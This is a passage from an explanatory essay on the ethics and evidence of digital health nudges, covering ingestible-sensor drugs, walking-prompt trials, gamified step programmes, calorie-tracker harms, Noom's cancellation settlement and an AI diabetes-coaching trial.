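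The benefit was much less clear. When the FDA approved the product, it noted that nobody had shown the system improved adherence. It also warned against using the system to track doses in real time or in an emergency, because the signal could arrive late or not at all. The approval therefore rested on the drug's known effects and the sensor's ability to record doses, not on evidence that recording them helped patients.

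Otsuka later sponsored a trial, published in 2022, in which people with schizophrenia had fewer psychiatric hospital admissions while using the system than in the months before. The result is encouraging, but the trial had no randomised control group, so it can't show how much of the reduction the sensor caused. People often join such a study after a bad period and then improve anyway, and those willing to wear a patch may be more settled than those who refuse.

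Critics worried more about pressure. Some people with schizophrenia have delusions that others are watching them, and this product did monitor them. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer told *The New York Times* that the product could be ethical for a fully competent patient who wanted to bind themselves in advance, as people do with a commitment contract, but that digital drugs could also become a tool of coercion. A patient might fear that refusing the sensor would disappoint their doctor or alarm their family. The pressure would be greater if a hospital required the sensor for discharge or a court required it for release.

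Withdrawal is also harder than the app's settings suggest. A patient who texts STOP to a reminder service loses only the reminders, but one who blocks their psychiatrist from seeing their doses alerts the psychiatrist by doing so, and may expect a phone call about it. The right to withdraw protects people only if using it has few bad consequences for them. Someone whom doctors have previously detained in hospital could fear serious consequences, even if nobody intends to punish them. A trial could examine this by asking patients in private, through someone outside their care team, whether they felt free to refuse and whether they would choose the sensor again.

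Proteus filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and Otsuka bought its assets. Otsuka withdrew its application to sell Abilify MyCite in the European Union that same year. It is uncertain whether American patients can still get the product at the end of 2026. Cost, insurance cover and doctors' doubts about its value could all have limited its use, so its commercial troubles are not evidence that patients regretted using it.

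## Walking prompts and games, and how long their effects last

A refill reminder goes out when pharmacy records show a gap, whatever the patient is doing at the time. Walking apps can time their prompts to suit what someone is doing, because a phone and a wristband record whether they are sitting, driving or already on their feet. Better timing doesn't guarantee a lasting effect, though. In the first trial of a walking app called HeartSteps, researchers could no longer detect the effect of the prompts after about four weeks. The effects of games and payments for walking have lasted longer. But the trials give several reasons to doubt that programmes with longer-lasting effects influence people more legitimately.

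### How an app decides when to send a prompt

Smart-T, the smoking app that turned users' answers into messages, is a just-in-time adaptive intervention. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* (Hsu, Whelan and colleagues, 2024) explains the parts of such a programme using an app that gets people to sit less. The app's decision points, the times when it could act, fall throughout the user's waking hours. Its tailoring variables, the facts it uses about the user, are how long they have been sitting, the time of day, where they are and whether their calendar is free. Its options are to send a prompt or do nothing. A decision rule connects these parts by having the app send a prompt if the user has been sitting for 50 minutes, is not in a moving vehicle and is not busy.

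Users could accept some of these parts and reject others. Someone who likes being told to stand up may not want an app to read their calendar. A fixed rule like this one is also easy to disclose because it can be stated in one sentence.

Hsu and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of such programmes. Forty-four mainly tested whether the programme was practical and whether people would use it, and only 16 set out to test whether it worked. The average study lasted about ten weeks, which is too short to show much about how long effects last.

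### Randomising every prompt

A micro-randomised trial can show whether a particular prompt from a walking app made anyone get up, because the software randomises each person again at every decision point. An ordinary trial can show only whether the app works as a whole.

The first HeartSteps trial enrolled 44 adults for six weeks, and its analyses cover 37 of them, all healthy but sedentary. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) describes how software chose at random, five times a day, between suggesting a walk of two to five minutes (30% chance), suggesting a minute or two of movement to break up sitting (30%), and sending nothing (40%). This gave 7,770 decision points across the 37 participants.

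The researchers then compared the steps people took in the half-hour after a suggestion with the steps they took in the half-hour after the software withheld one. The software sent or withheld suggestions at random, so the two sets of half-hours should otherwise be alike. The comparison leaves out moments when a suggestion would have been pointless, including, according to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020), when the person was already walking or had stopped less than 90 seconds earlier.

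On average, a walking suggestion added 59 steps to the next half-hour, an increase of 24%. The suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. Since 59 steps is less than a minute of walking, most suggestions probably changed nothing and a few led to a walk.

The effect also declined steeply during the study, which the average doesn't show. At the start, a walking suggestion added an estimated 271 steps, more than doubling the usual number. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that the effect was no longer detectable by day 29. With only 37 participants, the study could have missed a small remaining effect.

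Even the early result doesn't show that people walked more over the whole day. Someone who walks at lunchtime because of a prompt may skip the walk they would have taken at four o'clock, much as some patients may only have ordered their statins earlier.

Participants had agreed to the study and had some control over the prompts. They could turn the suggestions off for one, two, four or eight hours, according to a 2021 paper also called *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*. How often they did this, and whether they did it more as the weeks passed, would be a better sign of unwelcome prompts than their step counts.

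### Why the prompts wore off

Habituation means responding less to a signal the more often it comes, as when people stop noticing the ticking of their own clock. Prompts can also become a burden, because they interrupt people and take effort to follow. Either would make the effect shrink over time, and step counts could look the same in both cases. But a burdened user is bothered by the suggestions and so has a complaint about the app, while a habituated user barely notices them.

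The gap may also have closed because the app succeeded. If people had begun to walk at those times without a prompt, they would have walked as much in the half-hours with no suggestion as in the others.

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) found that people who had recently received many suggestions seemed to respond less to the next one and to walk less afterwards. This is better evidence than an ordinary correlation, because chance largely determined who got many suggestions in a given week. It suggests that the prompts themselves were tiring people, or at least losing their effect.

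A later micro-randomised trial sent fewer prompts, about one text a day for six months. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied 108 people in a rehabilitation programme for heart patients. In the first month, a text raised steps in the next hour by 17% among people with a Fitbit and by 10% among people with an Apple Watch, though the 10% increase could be due to chance. After that, results differed between the two devices, so the trial doesn't show whether less frequent prompts keep working for longer.

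About half of the texts used the person's name, and this made no detectable difference. The effect was also similar on weekdays and weekends. This second finding isn't evidence against tailoring, because all the texts already suited the day and the weather, so the trial never compared tailored texts with untailored ones.

### Teaching the software to send fewer prompts

For the second version of HeartSteps, Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from feedback which actions score highest on a chosen measure. The measure was based on the number of steps in the half-hour after each decision about whether to send a suggestion. Software that maximized only this score would send too many suggestions, because each one might add a few steps now but make the next ones less effective.

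The team therefore had the software keep a running total, called the "dosage", as a stand-in for burden. The total starts at zero. At each of the five daily decision points, the software multiplies it by 0.95 and adds 1 if the user has received any suggestion since the last decision point. A single suggestion still adds about 0.77 to the total a day later and 0.17 a week later. For someone who received a suggestion every time, the total would climb towards 20.

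The software uses the dosage to estimate how much another suggestion would reduce future steps, and compares this with the steps it would probably add in the next half-hour. Because the gain is uncertain, the software draws a plausible value at random from its current estimate and sends the suggestion if that value exceeds the expected reduction. It updates its estimates every night. A user who responds well to suggestions and has had few lately will usually get one, but suggestions become less frequent after a user has had many.

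In simulations based on the first trial, this approach earned a higher total score than a standard algorithm for 29 of 37 simulated users. Its weaknesses showed when the first eight people used it. One did not respond to the suggestions at all. The software's estimate of the suggestions' benefit for this person fell below zero, but it still sent one at 20% to 40% of the available decision points, which Liao and colleagues thought was probably too often. Another person responded strongly at first and began to tire of the suggestions around 10 July, but the software did not start to cut back until 16 July.

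The unresponsive user kept getting prompts partly because the team always kept the probability of sending one above zero and below 100%. This randomness lets researchers learn from the data afterwards. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, acknowledge that it probably made the suggestions less effective for participants. A trial can reasonably do this if participants have agreed to take part in research. A commercial app that keeps sending unhelpful prompts in order to learn from them would need to tell its users.

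The larger problem is that the software counted burden only when it reduced steps. A user who hated the suggestions but obeyed them would have counted as a success and received more suggestions. Papers on reinforcement learning report "regret", but this is a technical measure of the software's performance. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the gap between the score the software achieved and the score it would have achieved by always choosing the best action. Regret in this sense can be very low even when users wish they had never installed the app.

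The newest version of HeartSteps will have a different goal, which is to improve how users feel about physical activity. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that these feelings seem to be a better predictor of whether people keep exercising than short bursts of walking are. The team therefore plans to pair walking suggestions with something pleasant and to measure success by how users feel about physical activity.

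This is kinder than counting steps and may well last longer. It also makes Pettigrew's problem of the changed judge worse, because if software makes people like exercise, they will also be more likely to approve of having been prompted.

### Mindfulness prompts for smokers

*Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to people trying to quit smoking and found an effect only towards the end. For two weeks around their quit date, 38 smokers wore a chest strap and two wrist sensors. Algorithms were supposed to detect stress from breathing and heartbeat, and smoking from breathing and hand movements. At randomly chosen moments, the phone showed a short mindfulness exercise or an encouraging message. About half the time, it then asked how the person felt.

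The sensors largely failed. Participants completed only six sets of questions after the system had detected a bad mood and five after it had detected smoking, less than 2% of the total. Nearly all the prompts therefore arrived when the system had detected no problem, so the trial could not test whether help works better in a difficult moment.

The equipment was also demanding, and only 24 of the 38 people wore it on at least eight of the 14 days. Only 16 of those 24 completed at least 60% of the exercises, and the main analysis covers these 16. In the final week, their average score for negative mood was 1.98 on a five-point scale after a prompt and 2.07 without one. Neither craving nor motivation to quit differed detectably.

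Vinci and colleagues suggest that people needed practice before the exercises helped. That could explain why the effect grew while the effect of HeartSteps faded, since a mindfulness exercise teaches a skill and a suggestion to take a walk does not. But the result is fragile, because it was the only one of 27 comparisons to pass the team's threshold. If the prompts did nothing and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one such result.

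In an earlier report on the same people, participants named the just-in-time aspect as one of their favourite parts of the programme, although the system had almost never detected the moments it was designed for. They may just have liked getting help during the day. But if they thought the phone could detect when they were struggling, their endorsement was not informed, because it hardly ever did.

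### Games and payments for walking

Gamification means using points, levels and other game features outside games. Two American trials tested it on enough people and for long enough to give some evidence of how long its effects last.

*Effect of Gamification, Financial Incentives, or Both to Increase Physical Activity* (Fanaroff, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports the BE ACTIVE trial of 1,062 patients, with an average age of 67, who had heart disease or a raised risk of it. They agreed online to take part and received a fitness tracker. Each then chose a goal of at least a third more steps than usual, or at least 1,500 more. After that, software assigned them to a game, payments, both or neither, so they had some choice over their goal but none over which of these they received.

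*What motivates participants* (Ryu, Farraday and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Players received 70 points every week and lost 10 for each day they missed their goal. Those who met it on at least four days, and so kept at least 40 points, went up a level, and the others went down. Every eight weeks, players in the two lowest of the five levels restarted in the middle one and could change their goal. Each player also chose a friend or relative to support them, and that person received a weekly email about the player's progress. People in the payment group started each week with $14 in an account and lost $2 for each day they missed their goal. Both designs rely on loss aversion, like the "redeemable deposit" for smokers, but they do so openly.

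The programme ran for a year. For the next six months, everybody got what the control group had been getting, a daily text saying whether they had met their goal.

*Effectiveness of Behaviorally Designed Gamification Interventions With Social Incentives* (2019) reports the results of STEP UP, which tested three versions of a similar game on 602 overweight employees of the consulting firm Deloitte for 24 weeks, with another 12 weeks of follow-up. *Association between behavioral phenotypes and response to a physical activity intervention* explains how the versions differed. In the competitive version, groups of three received a weekly email ranking their members. In the collaborative version, one member's steps counted for the whole group each day. In the supportive version, a friend or relative received weekly reports.

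The table shows how many more daily steps each group gained than its control group. The last column is the follow-up figure divided by the figure during the programme.

| Trial and group | Extra steps during the programme | Extra steps at follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BE ACTIVE, game | 538 | 460 | 85% |
| BE ACTIVE, payments | 492 | 328 | 67% |
| BE ACTIVE, game and payments | 868 | 576* | 66% |
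| STEP UP, competition | 920 | 569* | 62% |
| STEP UP, support | 689 | 428 | 62% |
| STEP UP, collaboration | 637 | 126 | 20% |

*Statistically significant at follow-up by the trial's own standard.

Both papers report that only one group's gain lasted, the combined group in BE ACTIVE and the competitive group in STEP UP, but the table suggests that the groups differed less clearly. In STEP UP, competition and support kept the same share of their effect, and competition's remaining effect was statistically significant because it had started higher. In BE ACTIVE, the game alone kept the largest share of all. The margins of error are too wide to rank the groups by durability. For example, the true follow-up figure for the combined group could be between about 200 and 950 steps. But it would be wrong to say that the gains from support, or from the game alone, disappeared.

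Shorter programmes seem to have had smaller lasting effects. Agarwal, Waddell and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity*, found that a 12-week game with payments modestly increased walking among overweight veterans, but not during the eight weeks afterwards. The trial had 180 participants, so it could easily have missed a small remaining effect. *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults* tested an even shorter programme on users of a platform that pays people for their steps. For two weeks, some users could earn 20 times the usual rate, or about $2 for 10,000 steps. The effect vanished within two weeks of the offer ending.

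A game's effect can persist while the game continues. *Effect of Behaviorally Designed Gamification With Social Incentives on Lifestyle Modification* reports that by the end of a year-long trial with diabetes patients, competition had increased daily steps by 606 and support by 503. People may get used to a game more slowly than to a repeated prompt because their position in the game keeps changing, or because other people are involved.

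The control group in BE ACTIVE also ended the 18-month study taking about 1,200 more steps a day than at the start, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), which funded the trial. That increase is larger than the extra gain from any of the games or payments. The tracker, the goal and the daily text may explain much of it, but every group had these, so the trial can't separate their effect from that of people's own determination. If a plain daily text produces most of the increase, there is less reason to add techniques that people might object to.

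### What the walkers thought of the methods

Ryu and colleagues interviewed 55 people from the three BE ACTIVE groups with a game or payments, choosing those whose step counts had changed most and least. All had completed the trial, so the interviews left out anyone who quit because they disliked the programme. They are still some of the best evidence on how people judge these methods, because the questions covered each part of the programme.

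Many participants valued being accountable to someone and welcomed the monitoring rather than just tolerating it. One person in the payment group said the incentive was not the money: "It was more that somebody was watching me." Some of those who had changed least also liked having to answer for a missed day.

People who had increased their steps a lot tended to enjoy the game's competition, while others found it irrelevant or thought a trophy silly at their age. One called this feature "kinda dumb". Some players hadn't realised they were in a game, so they couldn't have had a view on whether it was an acceptable way to influence them.

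Interviewees also said that $2 a day was too little to motivate them. Yet the payment group as a whole walked 492 steps a day more than the control group, which got the same daily text without the money. The interviewees may have been right about themselves, or losing $2 may have bothered them more than they noticed or cared to admit. In the second case, their approval of the programme was partly based on a mistaken idea of how it had influenced them. A team that wanted an informed judgement could show participants the trial's results before asking whether they were happy to have been influenced in that way.

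### Why an effect lasts or fades

An effect can outlast a programme because the behaviour has become a habit. According to Švihrová and colleagues, habits form when people repeat an action in a stable setting, so that the setting comes to trigger it. Some BE ACTIVE participants began to park further from entrances, which a person can go on doing for years without thinking about it. Others walked round the grocery store several times to reach their goal. They are less likely to keep doing this without the tracker, because it makes little sense unless something is counting their steps.

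People can also keep a skill or a belief. One participant had no idea before the study how many steps they took, and they won't lose what they learned during it when the texts stop. iCanQuit's lessons in accepting a craving may work the same way. This kind of change is easier to defend than a habit, because the person can say what they learned and decide whether they still agree with it.

The effect may instead have lasted because part of the programme never stopped. In both trials, people still had their trackers during the follow-up, and in BE ACTIVE they still got a text every day. The results therefore show how much of the effect remained after the points and money ended, but not how much would remain without the trackers and texts. To find out, a team could randomise people again at the end of the programme, so that only half kept them.

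Effects also fade for different reasons. Habituation probably explains much of the decline in HeartSteps. The loss of a reward is the most likely explanation on the step-payment platform, as it was for most of the company employees whom Royer and colleagues paid to use a gym. Sometimes people's goals change. A patient who injures a knee or takes up swimming has good reason to ignore a step target. BE ACTIVE let struggling players revise their goals every eight weeks, so that someone whose goal had changed didn't have to keep failing at the old one. *Advancements and challenges in methodological approaches for game-based health interventions* describes a similar trial, ENGAGE, in which people who chose their own goals and started on them immediately made the largest gains. Giving people control over the goal therefore doesn't have to make a programme less effective.

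### Whether a lasting effect is more legitimate

It is reasonable to argue that a lasting effect is a sign of legitimate influence. During a programme, people may take part only because it pays them or ranks them against their colleagues. Once it ends, they are free to return to their old habits. Walking takes time and effort, so people who keep it up seem to have adopted the goal as their own.

The argument works only if people keep walking because they still think it worthwhile. They might instead keep walking because a low step count makes them uneasy, and that dependence can last as long as the device does. Habits are a milder case, since people follow them without much thought. They are useful for health but poor evidence of what a person would say on reflection.

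A short-lived effect can also be welcome. Someone recovering from a heart operation might want daily encouragement for the month when exercise frightens them, and nothing afterwards. If their response to the prompts has faded by week six, the prompts may already have served their purpose. Quit Sense stops its messages by design, and that doesn't make it less legitimate.

In one respect, a lasting influence needs more justification than a brief one. A user who regrets agreeing to walking prompts can turn them off, which may end their effect. But if an app has changed how someone feels about exercise, deleting it won't undo the change. Most people would welcome that particular change, but the longer an effect lasts after the user stops using the app, the more the developer should explain before the user agrees to it.

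Whether an influence is worth accepting depends partly on how long its effects last. A few weeks of interruptions are easier to justify for years of better health than for two weeks of extra steps. If the benefit depends on prompts that never end, the app should ask for consent repeatedly, not only on the first day.

Step counts alone don't show whether players valued the exercise or what they thought of the method. One player in BE ACTIVE, among those whose steps had changed least, said of exercise, "Oh, I hate it." But they had kept exercising, "even though I force myself to do it", and believed it had helped them lose weight. They also thought they had picked the wrong support partner.

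## Tracking apps that users came to regret

Researchers have mostly had to turn to social media and eating-disorder clinics, beyond interviews with people who finished a trial, to hear from users who came to dislike an app. This evidence is more direct than dropout figures because users describe what bothered them. But it is patchy, and few researchers asked these users whether they would rather not have been influenced at all.

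### Nearly 14,000 negative posts

In *Living well?*, Sheen, Porter and colleagues (2025) searched X (formerly Twitter) for complaints about the five top-earning fitness apps that worked without extra equipment. These included MyFitnessPal, which counts calories, and Strava, which records runs and bike rides. The team collected 58,881 posts that mentioned the apps and used a list of negative words to pick out 13,799 of them. Of these, 61% were about MyFitnessPal.

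Software then sorted the posts into ten topics by which words tended to appear together, and selected 20 typical posts from each. Researchers read these and discarded four topics that were mostly automated messages or repeated the others. They grouped the remaining six topics into five themes, so their account of how users felt is based on about 120 posts.

This is a good way to find out what kinds of complaint exist, but it can't show how common they are. The word list picked out 23% of posts, but that figure can't be used as a rate of regret because some of those posts weren't complaints. Two of the discarded topics contained automatic posts announcing how much weight someone had lost, probably because "lost" was counted as negative. The posts also don't show how many people used the apps happily or stopped using them without posting. Many of the posts were jokes, which makes regret harder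 to identify. A user who told MyFitnessPal to leave them alone after a takeaway and a tub of ice cream may have been ashamed, or may have enjoyed the joke and kept using the app.

### Targets, reminders and lost streaks

Some users complained about the daily calorie limits that the app calculated from the weight they wanted to reach. Sheen and colleagues point out that these limits can be unrealistic or unsafe because they are based on the user's desired weight rather than public-health advice. One user reported a target of minus 700 calories a day. Another advised people to use MyFitnessPal only for recording what they ate, because nobody could keep to the limits it prescribed. Users who choose a weight to aim for have not necessarily agreed to the daily limit that follows from it.

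Other targets didn't fit people's lives. One breastfeeding mother couldn't find a way to record the extra energy she was using. Another user logged a banana and got a reminder to limit their sugar.

MyFitnessPal's reminders to log meals often arrived when users least wanted to log them. One user put off logging dinner because they were ashamed of eating a takeaway pizza. Others avoided entering certain foods, or joked about recording smaller portions than they had eaten. This kind of guilt makes users feel worse and also makes their records less accurate.

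Tracking can also produce results that look like success. After eating too much at lunch, one user felt "miserably stuffed" and said they were going to the gym. A trial that measured gym visits would count this as a benefit of the app. Sheen and colleagues cite earlier research by Etkin, who found that measuring an activity led people to do more of it but enjoy it less.

Streaks, which count how many days in a row a user has met a target, caused disappointment too. One MyFitnessPal user had logged their food for 97 days in a row, three short of a 100-day streak, when they missed a day and the count returned to zero. Like the game in BE ACTIVE, a streak relies on loss aversion, but the penalty for a missed day is much harsher. An app could instead display "97 of the last 98 days", which would be just as true and would give people less reason to give up.

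### Apple Watches that showed false step counts

Posts can't show whether disappointing numbers make people feel bad, or whether people who already feel bad are more likely to post about them. Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, addressed this by randomising the numbers. They gave adults on the American West Coast an Apple Watch to wear for five weeks. It displayed no step count during the first week. After that, one group saw accurate counts, a second saw counts 40% too low, and a third saw counts 40% too high. A fourth group saw accurate counts and also took a short online course on how people think about exercise. The results cover 162 people, about 40 in each group. The table shows the average changes from the start of the study.

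| | Accurate counts | Low counts | High counts | Accurate counts and course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | +211 | 0 | −275 | +166 |
| Belief that one's activity is adequate (1 to 7) | +0.29 | −0.16 | +0.14 | +0.61 |
| Mental health (1 to 5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Self-esteem (1 to 5) | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.6 | +0.9 |
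| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | −2.4 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

A typical person in the low-count group walked about 7,000 steps a day but saw a count of about 4,200. No group detectably changed how much it walked. Compared with people who saw accurate counts, those who saw low counts thought less of their activity, ate less healthily, and did worse on mental health, self-esteem, heart rate and blood pressure.

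Zahrt and colleagues call their results preliminary, because they compared many outcomes without correcting for chance findings. The mental health result is more convincing than those for blood pressure and heart rate. Mental health improved in every group except the one that saw low counts, as one would expect if the low counts did the damage. Blood pressure fell only in the comparison group, which saw accurate counts and took no course. It rose in all the other groups, including the one that saw accurate counts and took the course, so the fall in the comparison group may have been due to chance. Discouragement can't explain why heart rate rose almost as much with high counts as with low ones.

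The trial does not support altering step counts for users' own good, whether by showing too few to spur them on or too many to encourage them. Inflated counts did not make people think better of their activity than accurate ones did, perhaps because 9,800 steps still falls short of the familiar 10,000-step goal. The deception would also be hard to keep up, since the team had to exclude 11 people who strongly suspected their counts were false. Even if it had worked, it would not have been legitimate influence, because it depends on people not knowing about it.

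The course was an honest alternative that used three short videos to explain that beliefs about exercise can affect health. Participants then practised counting housework and other everyday effort as exercise. Compared with people who only got accurate counts, they came to see their activity as more adequate and reported better everyday functioning. Some of this may only show that they had learned which answers the researchers hoped for. But they knew what the course was meant to change and why, so they could reject it.

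The team told participants that the study was about making trackers more accurate, and explained the deception at the end. That would have been an ideal time to ask participants whether they minded, but the listed outcomes do not include this.

### What patients say about calorie counters

The changes in mental health in the step-count trial were small. People with eating disorders have made more serious complaints about calorie counters. In *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders*, Levinson, Fewell and Brosof (2017) surveyed 105 people with a diagnosed eating disorder. About three quarters had used MyFitnessPal, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. In *My fitness pal usage in men*, Linardon and Messer (2019) surveyed 122 men, recruited mainly through fitness-related social media. Nearly 40% of the men who used the app thought it had contributed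 to eating disorder symptoms to some extent.

Eikey (2021), in *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, interviewed 24 women at university about how such apps affected them. The women described fixating on numbers and said the apps triggered or worsened symptoms. Some had developed rigid rules about food or set themselves increasingly extreme goals.

These statements are good evidence that the influence was unwelcome but weak evidence that the apps caused the illness. People looking back can't know what would have happened without the app, and people who already restrict their food have an obvious reason to use a calorie counter. People may also blame an app for harm without regretting that they used it. *Using an app to count calories* (Messer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,357 adults. Those who tracked calories to change their weight or shape were more likely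 than those who tracked for health reasons to say that the app had contributed to symptoms such as anxiety about food, but as a group they also rated the app as more helpful. Some of them may have held both views, so a questionnaire only about satisfaction would have missed the harm.

### What the randomised trials found

Moody, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*, reviewed 27 studies of trackers and disordered eating, which includes fasting, bingeing and purging, with or without a diagnosable illness. In seven of the eight surveys that measured overall disordered eating at a single point in time, tracker users had more of it than non-users. This may be partly because people who worry about their weight are more likely to download a calorie counter. People's motives for tracking also seem to matter. Hahn et al. (2024) followed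 138 young adults for four years, and according to Moody and colleagues, disordered eating increased among those who used apps to manage their weight, while the type of app made no difference.

Three trials assigned people at random to use a tracker or not.

| Tracker and period of use | Participants | Disordered eating, compared with people not given the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| MyFitnessPal, one month | About 200 undergraduate women | No detectable difference |
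| MyFitnessPal, 15 weeks spread over a year | 250 adults in a weight-loss programme | No detectable difference |
| Fitbit, ten days | 262 undergraduate women | Less dietary restraint and less binge eating |

The one-month trial, *Introducing Dietary Self-Monitoring to Undergraduate Women via a Calorie Counting App* (Hahn, Kaciroti and colleagues, 2021), is probably the most reliable. Moody and colleagues judged that only this trial had enough participants to detect a difference. The weight-loss trial lost more than a fifth of its participants, many of whom had not used the app as intended, and the Fitbit trial had flaws in its randomisation. Hahn, Kaciroti and colleagues had expected MyFitnessPal to raise the risk of eating disorders, according to the registration on Veeva's *Tracking Our Lives Study*, so they were not hoping to show that it had no effect.

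However, these women were unlikely to develop problems. *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, which used data from the same trial, says the team excluded anyone who had ever had a diagnosed eating disorder, who scored high on a test of risk, or who had tracked their diet in the past year. The trial could also have missed a rare harm. If the app harmed one woman in fifty, it would have affected only about two of the roughly 100 who used it.

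The trial results and the patients' reports can both be right, because a month of calorie counting may do most people no harm and still make an existing eating disorder worse. Researchers could hardly justify testing this by giving a calorie counter to people at high risk. But they could recruit people who already use one and randomise half of them to a version that hides the numbers, with a clinician available to both groups.

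*Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* considers an imaginary user, Elisa, whose self-worth depends heavily on what others think of her. She has exercise bulimia, a compulsion to burn off calories, and she uses MyFitnessPal. A company that does not know Elisa is ill could say it does not set out to exploit her illness. That excuse becomes weaker once her entries show that she eats very little and exercises a great deal.

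Some trackers show a warning when a user's intake is very low. Moody and colleagues report that people commonly find ways around such safeguards, and that some of the women Eikey interviewed found the warnings motivating. An app that stopped calculating lower targets when intake was that low would at least not be helping the user eat less.

### Users who were glad to keep counting

Other people value the same features. *Men's Perceptions of a Gender-Tailored eHealth Program Targeting Physical and Mental Health* reports interviews with men who had used MyFitnessPal as part of a wider programme. They were overwhelmingly positive about the app, and many still used it routinely. A 59-year-old said tracking his calories was "the thing that I got most success out of". Another thought it stopped him from eating without noticing. These comments come close to endorsement, because the men had tried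 the method, could explain how it affected them and chose to continue. Men who disliked the programme may have been less willing to give an interview.

*Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes* analysed a year-long trial in which people recorded their weight and received only occasional, unobtrusive reminders. It found no sign that the tracking contributed to disordered eating, and people's eating habits tended to become healthier. The researchers attribute these results partly to the restrained reminders. That is plausible, but people chose how regularly to weigh themselves, so the analysis can't show that the reminders contributed to the results.

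Users who feel guilty about what they record may abandon the tracker to avoid the feeling, or become stuck in disordered habits, according to *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies* (Wallace et al., 2025). A developer who judged the app by continued use would count the users who got stuck as satisfied.

### Noom and the difficulty of cancelling

Users of Noom, a subscription weight-loss app, sued the company in May 2020. According to Hunton's *Fitness App Agrees to Pay $56 Million to Settle Class Action*, they alleged that Noom had misrepresented its trial period, automatic enrolment and cancellation steps. Fox Business' *Diet app Noom reaches $62M settlement over allegedly hard-to-cancel renewals* reports that the "risk-free" trials allegedly led to non-refundable charges of up to $199. According to Ad Law Access' *Noom to Pay Over $60M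 to Cancel Automatic Renewal Suit* (2022), customers who wanted to cancel had to message their "coach", which was actually a bot that then sent them instructions for cancelling through Apple's or Google's app store.

In 2022, Noom agreed to a settlement of $56 million in cash and $6 million in subscription credits. It denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The allegations were about Noom's billing, not its advice on eating. A subscriber who lost weight and enjoyed the lessons could still have been furious about the charges, and one who got a prompt refund could still have regretted months of worrying about food. The size of the settlement measures neither kind of regret. UNC Law's *Diet App Noom Agrees to Pay $56 Million To Settle Class Suit* reports that it covered customers whose subscriptions had renewed automatically between May 2016 and October 2020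 and who had not received a refund, some of whom were presumably happy to continue.

The number of people who claimed money would not be a good measure either. Reed Smith's *Renew without ado* says the settlement covered about two million customers, which works out at $28 each before any legal fees. Yet UNC Law gives expected payments of $30 to $167, so whoever made that estimate must have assumed that many people would not claim. Some of them were probably content, and others may never have heard about the settlement.

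Paying again is also weak evidence of endorsement when a subscription renews automatically, because the user need not decide to renew. Under the settlement, Noom had to get customers' separate agreement to automatic renewal, through a tick box or digital signature, and add a cancel button to their account pages. Top Class Actions adds that Noom could no longer charge people who had not used the app in the 12 months after their full subscription began, unless they expressly agreed to renew. This rule makes not using the app a reason to stop charging, although a year is a long time for users to pay before it applies.

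Even when a cancel button ends the charges, people can find it hard to leave an app they have come to dislike, because deleting it could mean losing a 97-day streak or years of recorded runs. Letting users take their records with them would make leaving easier. The company could then ask them separately about the advice, the tracking and the price, since a cancellation alone does not show which of these they regretted.

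## AI coaches tested in trials

Noom's customers said the "coach" they had to message about cancelling was a bot. Researchers have tested only a few real AI coaching agents in randomised trials. In one trial, people given an AI programme used it more, but liked it less, than people given a human-led one.

### A diabetes programme without a human coach

People with prediabetes have blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes. The standard help in the United States is the Diabetes Prevention Program, a year-long course on diet, exercise and weight loss. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that people who complete a human-led version are 58% less likely to develop diabetes, but that problems with scheduling and availability keep many from taking part.

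Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, tested whether software could do the coaching. They studied 368 adults who had prediabetes and were overweight or obese. They randomly referred 183 to Sweetch, an app that comes with a digital scale and has no human coach, and 185 to programmes in which coaches taught groups remotely. All participants had given written consent and were willing to accept either type of programme. After the referral, the research team did not encourage anyone to use the programme.

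Participants achieved the composite main outcome if they met at least one of three targets after 12 months and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, had not reached the diabetes range of 6.5% or more. The results for each target come from the review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*.

| Target at 12 months | AI-led | Human-led |
|---|---|---|
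| Lost at least 5% of body weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised at least 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points* | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| **Met at least one target (main outcome)** | **31.7%** | **31.9%** |

*Only for people whose HbA1c was in the prediabetes range at the start, 130 in each group.

The blood-sugar target accounts for up to 35 of the 58 successes in the AI group, and it is not very demanding. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, describes Alive-PD, an earlier automated programme that researchers compared with usual care. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by an average of 0.26 points in the programme and 0.18 points with usual care. If people can get that close to the target without any coaching, some of the successes in both groups of the Sweetch trial probably had little to do with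 either kind of coach.

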